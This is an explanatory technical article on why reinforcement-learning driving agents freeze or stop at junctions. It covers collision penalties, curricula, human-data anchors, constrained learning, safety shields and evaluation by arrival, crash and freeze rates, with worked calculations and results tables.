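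A temporary bonus can serve the same purpose as a temporary discount. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a walking robot that received its main reward only near the end of an episode but was penalised throughout, and more heavily when it walked. The designers added a reward for any movement towards the target and removed it after a few training iterations. At a junction, such a bonus would have to be large. If the penalty is 10 and a beginner crashes in 60% of attempts, an arrival must be worth more than 15 for trying to be better, on average, than staying stopped.

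### Easier crossings first

A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that starts easy and gets harder. It lowers the crash rate without changing the penalty.

The simplest version starts with light traffic. Suppose cars arrive at random, and a beginner who ignores them crashes in 60% of attempts. With a tenth of the traffic, the same beginner would crash in about 8.8%, just under the break-even rate of 9.1% for a penalty of 10. Attempts would then earn a slightly positive reward on average, and an agent that learns to look first would earn much more. The designer can then add traffic gradually, keeping the crash rate below break-even. If traffic increases too soon, an agent that has learned to cross a nearly empty road without looking starts to crash and learns to stop.

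The 2022 study *State Dropout-Based Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* kept the traffic the same but, early in training, gave the PPO agent the future positions of up to five surrounding cars over the next four time steps. It later withdrew this information. One version of the curriculum removed the furthest remaining time step after each phase of training, until none was left. The other let the agent choose how much of the information to give up, and gave it a bonus reward for giving up more. No agent had the information in testing. The other cars followed fixed paths and did not react, and the time limit at four-way junctions was 150 seconds.

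| Driver | Arrived, T-junctions | Arrived, four-way junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 90.9% | 84.3% |
| PPO, no curriculum | 92.7% | 81.3% |
| PPO, information removed in phases | 99.4% | 92.7% |
| PPO, agent chooses what to give up | 99.4% | 93.8% |

The agents with a curriculum also levelled off earlier, after about 7.3 and 8.5 million steps at four-way junctions, compared with 9.3 million without one. These figures come from the best of three runs for each method. The study does not separate crashes from timeouts, so it can't show whether the curriculum reduced stopping. It is surprising that the information helped so much, because four steps cover only 0.4 seconds. The bonus in the last version is risky because a parked car can collect it at every step until time runs out. The bonus evidently did not stop that agent from driving, but it might with a heavier collision penalty.

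An earlier study, *Automatically Generated Curriculum based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Environment* (2018), does report crashes and timeouts separately. Qiao, Muelling and colleagues trained a DQN agent to cross from a stop sign through traffic that never slowed for it. They divided the task into six, according to where the first approaching car started, and used an algorithm to choose the next task from the agent's recent rewards. A comparison agent trained on the six tasks in random order. Both agents trained for 100,000 iterations and were then tested on 1,000 random scenarios with a limit of 200 seconds.

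| Driver | Collided | Unfinished | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 2.2% | 10.5% | 87.3% |
| DQN, random order | 25.6% | 16.2% | 58.2% |
| DQN, automatic curriculum | 13.5% | 4.4% | 82.1% |

The curriculum reduced both kinds of failure, so the agent's lower crash rate did not come from waiting more. Much of the benefit was faster learning, however, since the agent trained in random order also reached about 80% with 250,000 iterations. The method also changed which experiences the agent stored, favouring those from tasks that were going well, so the order of the tasks may not explain all of the improvement. The hand-written rule still crossed more often than either agent, with far fewer collisions.

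*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) withdraws the extra information in a single step. A small "teacher" network first learns to drive by reinforcement learning, using the exact positions of nearby vehicles. A larger "student" network then drives using only camera-style images, and learns to match what the teacher would have done in each situation the student gets into. The student never learns from a collision penalty, so early crashes can't teach it to stop. It can still copy a teacher that has learned to stop, so the problem has to be solved while training the teacher, which takes less compute. After adaptation to realistic images, the student scored 38.5 on the HUGSIM driving benchmark, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained on human driving.

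### Staying close to human driving

Human drivers cross junctions, so a network trained to copy them will sometimes cross from the start. But the copied policy may still crash too often for crossing to be worthwhile under a severe penalty, and a run of crashes in later training can teach the agent to stop crossing. A more durable method is to keep comparing the agent with human drivers throughout training.

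In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) did this with only 30 minutes of data, made up of 200 recorded nine-second scenes in which an expert drove a Waymo car by hand. They trained a network to predict the driver's actions, then froze it as an "anchor". A new network learned to drive from scratch by PPO in self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. At each step, training also penalised it for differing from the anchor. The run took 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, and finished in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

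The penalty for differing is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Its direction matters here. They measured it from the anchor to the agent, which makes it very costly for the agent to rule out an action that a human might take. In the one-decision model, the slope becomes

q(1 − q)[(1 − p)G − pC] + λ(h − q)

where h is the anchor's probability of going. As q approaches zero, the reward's part of the slope vanishes but the anchor's part approaches λh, so there is always a push back towards trying.

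Take the beginner who loses 5.6 per attempt, at a gap where a human would always go. With λ = 0.075, the value in the paper, the chance of going settles at 0.075/5.6, or 1.3%. An entropy bonus of the same weight would leave it at practically zero. With the paper's milder penalty of 1, the beginner loses only 0.2 per attempt and keeps going 37.5% of the time. Once the agent is skilled enough for attempts to pay, the reward and the anchor both push it to take the gap, whereas an entropy bonus would go on making it hesitate. (PPO rescales advantages, so the exact percentages would differ in practice.)

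The experiment tested the agents on 10,000 unseen scenes in which the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as at-fault if the agent drove into a vehicle ahead of it.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Route covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 100.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 99.6% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 99.8% |
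| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 100.0% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 99.9% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data added little. The remaining collisions were milder, with 2.0% changing the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without human data. However, the car left the road about twice as often.

These results do not show that human data prevents stopping, because the agents trained without it did not stop either. They covered the whole route and, if anything, rushed it, finishing in 38 steps on average. The agents with an anchor took 64 steps, kept larger following distances and gave way at junctions. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the rush to discounting. Human data therefore made the agents more patient in this experiment, but the idea that it would keep an agent from stopping under a severe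 penalty remains a prediction of the model.

Imitation pushes the agent to wait wherever the recorded drivers waited, so recordings full of queues would do little to encourage it to cross. Imitation also teaches little skill. Driving by itself, the anchor trained on 30 minutes of recordings reached its goal safely in only 37% of scenes, and one trained on 30 hours did so in 67%. If the agent begins training as either anchor, a severe collision penalty would still need to start small and increase gradually.

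Imitation also cannot correct a reward that favours stopping, though it can hide the fault. Suppose the reward contains only a collision penalty of 10, and a skilled agent crashes in 1% of attempts. Each attempt loses 0.1 on average, so the best policy is to stay. With an imitation weight of λ = 0.075, the agent would still go 75% of the time at a gap where humans always go. A designer could easily conclude that the reward works, but the car would go less often if someone later reduced λ or raised the penalty. Human data may have hidden this fault in the agents that Lu and colleagues trained with both imitation and a penalty-only reward.

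An expert can also suggest actions while the agent trains, without a recording. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes advice for junctions without signals from the rule-based driver built into the CARLA simulator, which knows the state of every vehicle. The agent gets this advice only during training. Such advice could lead the agent to make crossings that it would otherwise avoid after early crashes.

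### Training bold and cautious drivers together

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained drivers under a range of collision penalties instead of choosing one in advance. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, draws new reward weights for each driver at the start of every episode and includes them in the shared network's input, so the network learns to drive under both heavy and light collision penalties. A driver cannot see anyone else's weights and has to cope with neighbours who may be reckless.

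| Reward term | Size | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the destination or a waypoint | +1 | fixed |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −weight | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −weight for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane position and direction, reversing | small amounts per second | varied |
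| Driving along the lane above 2.5 m/s | up to +0.0025 per second | fixed |
| Time | −0.000025 per second, only while moving | fixed |

The team switched off the time penalty whenever a car was stationary, to make drivers more willing to wait at lights and junctions. The small reward for speed made early training faster and helped the drivers avoid gridlock. The team also kept red lights to 10 seconds or less, so that drivers had little to gain by running them.

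With these weights, a beginner that has one goal left and crashes in 60% of attempts at 5 m/s gains by trying if its collision weight is below about 0.17. One driver in 18 has a weight that low. GIGAFLOW can simulate up to 5.76 million drivers at once, so as many as 320,000 of them would have a reason to keep trying to cross. The more cautious drivers can benefit from these attempts through the shared network, although the results of Wei and colleagues show that such transfer is not guaranteed.

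A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under 10 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Some skills appeared late. In a test where closed lanes forced all traffic into one lane, cars from the left lane merged reliably only after about 100 billion steps, a tenth of the full run. A designer who stopped training at one billion steps would have seen cars that drove forward and avoided collisions but could not get across.

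The team then tested the network on three outside benchmarks without further training. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan, where the previous best was 92.2, and 92 on a set of long CARLA routes, where the previous best was 83. Across three sets of CARLA routes, it had no blocked-vehicle failures and few timeouts. The team attributes a third of the network's CARLA infractions to gridlock among the simulator's own cars.

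For a long safety test in its own simulator, the team made every car cautious by setting its collision weight to 3, the top of the range. The cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to police. The comparison favours the network because every car was a copy of the same careful driver. The team had also removed the random disturbances used in training and made each car treat itself as slightly larger than it was.

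The cautious setting is lenient by the break-even calculation. The penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is 4, so a car with one goal left is better off going than never going at any crash risk below 20%. The cars drive far more safely than that because waiting reduces their reward so little. With GIGAFLOW's discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, a reward ten seconds away keeps 97% of its value. Such a car should accept a crash risk of no more than about 0.7% to save ten seconds, compared with the 52% estimated earlier for CaRL. A mild penalty can therefore produce careful driving if the agent is skilled, safe gaps do come, and the discount factor is high enough that waiting for them loses little reward.

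### Choosing the weights afterwards

Randomising the weights may only move the tuning elsewhere. Cornelisse and colleagues make this objection to GIGAFLOW, pointing to its nine reward terms and other randomised settings. They call such reward engineering laborious and brittle. Somebody still has to choose the ranges before training and one setting afterwards.

Choosing the collision weight after training is quicker, though, because each new value requires a test run instead of another ten days of training. The designer can measure the crash and arrival rates at each setting before choosing one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning the weights until the network drives as much as possible like a recorded driver whom the designer considers ideal. Rowe and colleagues also used this training scheme for their teacher, and the Tartu study, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*,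 used it with a narrower range of collision weights.

The ranges are harder to revise. The cautious setting already uses the highest collision weight in the range, so a team that wanted a stricter driver would have to train again with a wider range or run the network with a weight it was never trained on. If the wider range spread the weights evenly from 0 to 100, only about one beginner in 600 would have a reason to keep trying in the example above, and the cautious drivers would depend on that much smaller group for their practice. A designer could draw small weights more often than large ones, or raise the upper limit as the measured crash rate falls.

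## Enforcing safety outside the reward and predicting other drivers

A collision penalty is hard to choose because its effect depends on how well the agent drives. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set an acceptable crash rate instead. The agent receives a reward for arriving, the algorithm counts crashes separately, and training looks for the policy that arrives most often while crashing in at most a fraction d of episodes.

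### A collision penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way to solve this problem, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), is the Lagrangian approach. With a reward of 1 for arriving, the agent maximises

P(arrive) − λ[P(crash) − d]

Here λ, the Lagrange multiplier, does the work of the collision penalty. The algorithm adjusts it after each batch of episodes:

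λ ← max(0, λ + η[measured crash rate − d])

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent crashes more often than the limit allows and falls while it crashes less often.

Suppose the best crossing policy at a junction crashes in 5% of attempts and the limit d is 1%. An agent that crosses in every episode breaks the limit. If it crosses in 20% of episodes and stays put in the rest, it crashes in 1% of all episodes and arrives in 19%, the most the limit allows. In general, when the policy's crash rate p is above d, the best agent within the limit crosses in a fraction d/p of episodes. If d were 1 in 100,000, the agent in this example would cross once in 5,000 episodes, and if d were 0, it would never cross.

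At the solution, λ is 19, the penalty at which crossing and staying are equally good, because 0.95 − 0.05 × 19 = 0. With a fixed penalty of 18 the agent would always cross, and with 20 it never would. The constraint produces a policy that crosses some of the time, but if engineers deploy it by always taking its most probable action, a policy that crosses 20% of the time will never cross.

The limit applies to an average over episodes, so an agent whose crash rate is below it can gain by taking more risk. In the earlier mix of gaps, one in four has a 1% crash risk and the rest have a 40% risk. If each episode offers one gap, crossing only in the good gaps leads to a crash in 0.25% of episodes. With d = 1%, the best constrained policy also crosses in 2.5% of the bad gaps, since that raises arrivals and stays within the limit. The multiplier settles at 1.5, whereas a fixed penalty of 10 would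 rule out crossing in the bad gaps. A designer who wants every crossing to be acceptably safe has to limit the risk of each decision.

### How stopping comes back

The previous section's schedule kept the penalty low while the agent crashed often and raised it as the agent improved. A Lagrange multiplier instead rises fastest when the agent crashes most often.

The beginner who tries to cross in half of all episodes and crashes in 60% of attempts has a crash rate of 30% of episodes. With d = 1% and η = 0.1 per episode, λ rises by 0.029 per episode. Starting from zero, it takes 23 episodes to reach 0.67, the level at which this beginner's attempts are no longer worthwhile. If λ has reached 5 by the time the agent stops trying, it then falls by only 0.001 per episode, because a stopped agent has no crashes, and takes about 4,300 episodes to return to 0.67. By then, a PPO agent's probability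 of trying to cross may be tiny.

Unlike a fixed penalty, the multiplier λ can fall when the crash rate is below the limit d, so an agent that has stopped may start moving again. This can't happen when d = 0, because no crash rate is below zero. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which sets a collision limit of zero for groups of moving agents, caps the multiplier to limit its influence. Once λ reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed penalty, and whether the agent moves depends on the size of the cap.

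A designer can reduce the danger by starting with a loose limit and tightening it on a schedule, as with the collision penalty, or by using a small η so that the agent gets some practice first. Both approaches lead to more crashes during training. A Lagrangian agent can break its limit throughout training even if the multiplier eventually converges, because the update reacts only to crashes that have already happened. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an exercise on this problem.

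Adding a second constraint on arrivals would expose the problem. If the 5% crosser must arrive in at least 90% of episodes, it has to attempt 94.7% of them and will crash in 4.7%. No policy can meet both that requirement and a 1% crash limit, so both multipliers will keep growing. The designer can then see that the agent does not yet drive well enough, which would not be apparent from a parked car's perfect safety record.

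### What constrained agents do at a junction

In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a Lagrangian agent at a simulated four-lane intersection without signals. The agent gained 50 for arriving and lost 50 if it collided. The reward also penalised the remaining distance at every step, so the agent lost reward whenever it waited. A separate safety cost added 5 for a collision or for leaving the road, and smaller amounts for getting close to either, with a limit of 0.2 on the discounted total.

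The table compares that agent with four others. All of them build on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns value estimates and a policy together and adds an entropy bonus. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary traffic and the second is for left turns across denser traffic. A violation is an episode that ended in a collision or a similar safety failure.

| Safety method | Arrived | Froze | Violation |
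|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SAC) | 75.4 / 61.3% | 3.5 / 3.3% | 21.1 / 35.3% |
| Lagrangian | 74.5 / 67.8% | 13.1 / 9.4% | 12.4 / 23.1% |
| Backup policy takes over when risk is high | 43.0 / 36.9% | 42.0 / 47.3% | 15.0 / 15.8% |
| Fixed safety filter | 9.2 / 8.5% | 86.2 / 88.1% | 4.6 / 3.4% |
| Adaptive safety filter (the paper's method) | 92.3 / 86.3% | 3.2 / 5.8% | 4.5 / 7.9% |

In ordinary traffic, the constraint cut violations by 8.7 percentage points and raised freezing by 9.6, leaving arrivals almost unchanged. The agent also drove more safely when it did go, as violations fell from 22% to 14% of the episodes that ended in either an arrival or a violation. In the denser traffic, it arrived more often than plain SAC. The size of the trade-off between violations and freezing is uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs. In ordinary traffic, the Lagrangian agent's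 freezing rate had a standard deviation of 7.4 points.

The Lagrangian agent probably missed its limit as well. Each collision counts as 5 towards the limit of 0.2, which allows crashes in about 4% of episodes, or 7% if they happen five seconds in and are discounted. The agent's violation rate was well above that. Another agent in the comparison had a separate multiplier for each situation, which limits the risk of each decision instead of the average risk. It did worse on both measures, freezing in 22.1% of ordinary episodes and committing violations in 13.6%.

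In some experiments, constrained agents fail more often by violating the safety constraint than by freezing. The Lagrangian agent in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, whose multiplier started at 1 and moved with a step size of only 0.0001, froze in 1.7% of tests and crashed in 12.6%. On intersections with mixed traffic, *BAP-SRL* (2026) reports collision rates above 30% for unconstrained agents, about 23% for a standard Lagrangian version of PPO, and 9% for its own method, which adjusts the priority between reward and safety during training.

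Li and colleagues' own agent also replaces the average return as its objective, using the average over the worst share β of outcomes, a quantity called conditional value at risk. For a single attempt to cross, the worst outcomes include every crash, so the break-even collision probability is multiplied by β. With an arrival worth 1 and a collision penalty of 10, setting β = 0.25 lowers it from 9.1% to 2.3%, and β = 0.1 lowers it to 0.9%. Consistent with this, a smaller β generally reduced violations in the experiment, but at very small values the agent treated normal situations as hazardous and froze. The team chose β = 0.25.

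### Shields

A shield is a check between the policy and the car. At each step it compares the proposed action with a safety rule and replaces any action the rule does not certify, usually with braking. The collision penalty can then stay small, because preventing crashes no longer depends on what the agent has learned.

The best-known rule set for this purpose is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built from five principles: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as given and never taken, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. Each becomes a formula. For a car following another, the smallest safe distance is

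d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if that is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u that of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car behind takes ρ seconds to react, accelerates by up to a in the meantime, and then brakes by at least b, while the car in front brakes by at most B. With both cars at 10 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 14 metres. Below it the situation counts as dangerous, and after the reaction time the car behind must brake. If it is already stationary, it must not start driving.

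In *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Zhang, Kacem and colleagues used RSS to check a DQN agent at a junction where drivers give way to traffic from the right. The agent chose between driving at 5 m/s, driving at 1 m/s and braking. If RSS classed the situation as dangerous and the agent did not brake, the checker overrode it, penalised it by 0.1 per step, or did both, depending on the version. Each version drove 2,000 test episodes of up to 60 seconds.

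| Use of the RSS check | Arrived | Collided | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Penalty only | 88.2% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| Override only | 96.4% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Override and penalty | 98.6% | 0% | 1.4% |

The penalty alone quadrupled collisions. Once the car had crossed the stop line into a dangerous situation, it lost reward at every step, so it learned to drive on and end the penalty sooner. The override prevented this and also made learning faster. The break-even calculation would suggest the faster learning, because if the override stops most crashes, even an untrained car's attempts to cross are worth making.

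What the agent learns under a shield depends on which action the algorithm records. Suppose the policy proposes to go, the shield brakes, and nothing happens. If the algorithm records that outcome under "go", the agent learns that going earns no more than staying. Another exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about value networks, which should learn from the action the car executed.

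Braking is also not always the safe replacement. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a collision rate of 0.41 for a PPO agent whose filter replaced imminently unsafe actions with fallbacks such as hard braking, compared with 0.26 for plain PPO. A car that brakes in the middle of a junction may stay in the way for longer.

### When stopping is the only certified action

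No car can rule out every accident. A car surrounded by others on a highway, for example, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". RSS therefore assumes a reasonable worst case. If the formula allowed for unlimited braking by the car in front, the safe distance in the earlier example would grow from 14 to 20 metres, and every moving car would count as a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as the assumed maximum braking, because these determine how often the assumptions fail and whether traffic can flow.

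A safety rule that assumes the worst case can prevent a car from ever crossing a junction. Suppose the car needs 4 seconds to clear the junction from a standstill, and traffic on the other road may travel at 50 km/h. A vehicle just out of sight could cover 56 metres in that time. If the car can see only 40 metres along that road, the rule never allows it to start, even when the road is empty, and waiting does not help because the view stays the same.

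Where the view is good, the required gap matters more. If vehicles arrive at random at an average rate of r per second and the rule demands a gap of t seconds, the average wait is

(e^(rt) − 1 − rt)/r

With one vehicle every 3 seconds, a car waits on average about 4 seconds for a 4-second gap, 32 seconds for an 8-second gap, and two and a half minutes for a 12-second gap. In a test with a 20-second limit, a shield with generous margins can therefore time out as often as the overcautious rule of Isele and colleagues.

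Li and colleagues' fixed filter used a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the car is at a safe distance from an obstacle. The filter allowed that number to shrink only by a limited fraction at each step. Violations were rare, but the car froze in 86% of ordinary episodes, and in 82% with a second version of the filter that used a different formula. The paper describes a "conservative deadlock", in which a nearly stationary car also fails to collect the varied experience that would improve its policy.

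Most of these cars had left the start before they froze, however. The frozen episodes under the first filter must have covered at least 75% of the route on average to produce the reported overall figure of 78.5%. In the illustrated case, the car swerved right to avoid others and ended in a standoff with them. A filter that checks only the next moment can certify each step as safe until the car reaches a position where it cannot certify any way out.

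The adaptive filter loosens its margin when the policy is confident and tightens it when the policy is unsure. It measures confidence partly by how closely five value networks agree. This filter reduced freezing to 3.2% of episodes, with violations in 4.5%. Without any filter, the same agent froze in 0.1% of episodes but had violations in 10.1%. Loosening the margin gives up some of the certainty that shields are usually meant to provide, because a network can be confident and wrong.

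### The freezing robot problem

A planner can freeze even if it uses no shield and no learning. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) found that, beyond a certain level of complexity, existing planners for robots moving through crowds classified every forward path as unsafe. The robot then stopped or made unnecessary detours, which they named the freezing robot problem.

A planner may refuse to cross because its predictions spread out too far. Suppose it allows for each vehicle on the other road going 2 m/s faster or slower than it appears to. Four seconds ahead, a car 4 metres long could be anywhere within a 20-metre stretch. If the cars are 20 metres apart, measured nose to nose, these stretches cover the whole road. More precise predictions would leave gaps between these stretches.

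Trautman and Krause argue that the problem arises mainly because planners ignore how others respond to them, and that uncertainty has little to do with it. If those cars travel at 10 m/s, one passes every 2 seconds. A car that needs 4 seconds to cross will find no gap long enough, even if it predicts every position perfectly. People get through such traffic, and through dense crowds, because others slow down or step aside. A planner that predicts everyone else's path independently of its own leaves out this response. The conclusion that there is no way through follows from its model, but the model is wrong.

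Their remedy is to predict all the paths together, including the robot's. The model starts with a separate prediction for each person, then lowers the probability of any combination of paths that brings two people, or a person and the robot, too close together. In the likely combinations that remain, everyone gives way a little, and the robot follows its own path from one of them. Trautman (2013) tested the approach in a crowded university dining hall, in experiments totalling 488 runs.

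This failure doesn't come from a reward function or from training, since there was no training, so lowering a collision penalty or adding exploration would not address its cause. A learned agent can learn cooperation from experience, but only if the training traffic reacts to it. The agents of Isele and colleagues, for example, used gaps that other cars opened by braking. In log replay, other cars don't make room for the agent, so it learns not to expect them to.

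Relying on other drivers to make room is also risky, because some don't. RSS therefore treats right of way as something another driver gives. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that a careful car must never affect anyone else's movement. They say a car that changed lanes only into gaps where nobody had to adjust would block traffic in most societies.

### Learning what other drivers intend

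Better information about other drivers can make crossing worthwhile without any change to the reward. Suppose half of approaching drivers will give way, and pulling out in front of the others causes a crash 40% of the time. An agent that cannot tell them apart faces a 20% risk of a crash. If arriving is worth 1 and a collision costs 10, going loses 1.2 on average, so the agent should wait. If watching for a second lets it identify drivers correctly 95% of the time, the risk falls to 2% when a driver seems to be yielding, and going then earns 0.78 on average.

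In an early demonstration, *Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning* (Tram, Jansson and colleagues, 2018) tested two DQN agents at a simulated junction with up to four other cars. Each car had a hidden intention to take the right of way, give way, or slow down cautiously without stopping. One agent received only the current positions, speeds and accelerations. The other had a memory layer trained on sequences of four observations, so it could learn from how a car's movement changed.

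The agent with memory crashed in 0.85% of episodes and succeeded in 98%, which leaves timeouts of about 1.2%. The agent without memory crashed in 1.75% and succeeded in 87.5%, which leaves timeouts of about 10.8%. Fewer timeouts therefore account for more than nine-tenths of the improvement in success rate. The penalty was only 0.1 for a timeout and 2 for a collision, so the agent without memory lost little reward by waiting when it could not tell what the other drivers would do.

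In *Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (Tram, Batkovic and colleagues, 2019), the learned policy decided whether to go first, give way or follow a particular car, and a model-predictive controller planned the movement. Such a controller repeatedly computes the best trajectory for the next few seconds, about 3 in this case, subject to limits such as not hitting anyone. If no trajectory could carry out the policy's decision safely, the policy received a negative reward at once, before any crash. The earlier system had a simpler controller that could not look ahead.

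| Controller | Arrived, one crossing | Arrived, two crossings | Crashed, one / two | Timed out, one / two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 96.1% | 90.9% | 2.8 / 8.5% | 1.1 / 0.6% |
| Predictive | 97.3% | 95.2% | 1.2 / 3.6% | 1.5 / 1.2% |

(The last two columns were calculated from the published success rates and the share of failures that were collisions.) Crashes fell by more than half, and timeouts rose slightly. The team observed that the new agent tended to time out rather than risk a collision. This was reasonable because a timeout earned +0.5, half the reward for arriving. Training at the single crossing also took about 10,000 episodes instead of 40,000. An agent that gets a warning before each crash needs fewer crashes to learn, which shortens the period in which it might give up on crossing.

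Later work has kept this division of labour. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) has a learned policy suggest speeds to a cautious predictive planner, so the policy does not have to discover safe driving through crashes. At intersections, the combination had a 6.5% higher success rate and a 21.2% lower collision rate than the planner alone. Compared with PPO alone, success was 16.2% higher and collisions were 26.3% lower. The paper attributes the gain over the planner to more decisive crossing, with fewer episodes ending in a collision or a timeout.

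### Blocked views and edging forward

Parked cars and buildings can hide crossing traffic from an agent. In *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020) gave their DQN agent the distance it could see along each crossing lane and assumed that a car might be at the end of that distance, travelling at the speed limit. The agent could stop or drive at 1 or 5 m/s. They compared it with a hand-written rule that chose the fastest speed it could certify as safe against the same hidden car.

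With the sensor range cut to 40 metres, the rule failed because stopping was the only action it could guarantee to be safe. The learned agent, trained with a range of 70 metres, still drove through all the test scenarios. Its reward included a penalty for risk, so it could take some risk to make progress, whereas the rule allowed none. That makes the agent more useful at such a junction, but its crossings lack the rule's safety guarantee.

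The agent also chose the slow speed more often than the rule did and stopped less often. A second agent, which learned from collisions and arrivals but had no risk term, tended to drive fast towards a blocked view and then brake suddenly. Creeping makes sense because the view widens quickly near the end of an obstacle. If the corner of a parked van is b metres to the side of the car's sensor and x metres ahead of it, and the cross traffic runs y metres beyond the corner, the car can see a distance of

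b(1 + y/x)

along the other road. With b and y both 4 metres, it sees 8 metres when the corner is 4 metres ahead, 20 metres at 1 metre, and 57 metres at 0.3 metres. That last figure is just enough for the 4-second crossing that was impossible to certify with a 40-metre view. With the sensor 2 metres behind the car's nose, the nose is by then past the van but still short of the cross traffic. At 1 m/s the car can also stop within about 20 centimetres, so a shield can certify the approach when it cannot yet certify the crossing.

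This helps explain why crashes fell so sharply when Isele and colleagues added a creeping action. A designer should check that the agent has this action, that the shield permits it, and that the simulated sensor moves with the car. If the view never improves as the car moves forward, the agent gains nothing by creeping.

Edging forward also signals to other drivers that the car intends to go, and some of them will slow down. An agent can learn this only if the simulated drivers respond to it. In Tram and colleagues' simulation, the other drivers never changed their intentions, so the agent could infer those intentions but not influence them. If the simulated drivers always brake, the agent can learn that edging forward always works, and it will then do so in front of a real driver who has not seen it.

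## Testing whether an agent is stuck or careful

Almost any change that makes a car cross less often will lower its collision rate, so judging agents by that rate alone favours one that never crosses. A fair test measures three rates: the share of episodes that end in arrival, the share that end in collision, and the share that end in neither, which is the freezing rate.

The three rates also show how well the car drives when it goes. Suppose a hesitant agent arrives in 45% of episodes, crashes in 5% and freezes in 50%, while a more willing one arrives in 90%, crashes in 8% and freezes in 2%. The hesitant agent has the lower collision rate overall, but among episodes that end in an arrival or a crash, it crashes in 10%, compared with 8.2% for the willing agent.

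When a paper doesn't report collisions and timeouts separately, it can be impossible to tell why an agent failed. *A Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Autonomous Driving in Intersection Scenarios* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) reports only each driver's success rate and the average time of its successful runs. One rule-based driver, going straight on through random traffic, succeeded in 33.7% of tests. The paper suggests that such drivers failed because they could not detect cross traffic, which would mean that they crashed. But this driver's successful runs took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 for the trained agent, so it may also have run out of time in some tests because it waited too long.

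The collision rate and the rate of unfinished episodes must also come from the same episodes. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report unfinished episodes and warn that an overly conservative agent can collide less but leave more episodes unfinished. They trained agents in self-play and rewarded half of them for making their neighbours' networks less certain, which gave the other half harder situations to practise on. Their results on nuPlan suggest that this method reduced freezing without increasing collisions. It left 0.44% of episodes unfinished, compared with 1.27% for ordinary self-play, and the collision rates were 9.5% and 9.6% respectively.

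However, the paper gives a 99.1% rate of arriving without a collision in the same test, which is impossible if 9.5% of the same episodes include a collision. The rates must be percentages of different totals, so readers can't use them to work out what share of cars arrived, crashed or froze.

### Attention at a junction and a roundabout

*Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (Cao and Yun, 2022) is an early paper that reports all three rates. The car had 13 seconds to turn left at the Farama Foundation's junction or, in a second task, to take the second exit at a roundabout from the same simulator. Cao and Yun trained agents with DQN, PPO and A2C (an older policy-gradient method) for 60,000 episodes and tested each for 10,000.

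They then added attention to the DQN agent. This network component weights each nearby vehicle so that those most relevant to the car's next move have the most influence on its decision.

| Agent | Junction: arrived / collided / froze | Roundabout: arrived / collided / froze |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 29.2 / 56.9 / 13.9% | 34.0 / 14.7 / 51.3% |
| A2C | 34.5 / 65.5 / 0% | 46.4 / 7.2 / 46.5% |
| PPO | 35.5 / 64.5 / 0% | 74.4 / 20.5 / 5.1% |
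| DQN with attention | 52.6 / 14.6 / 32.9% | 83.9 / 12.8 / 3.3% |

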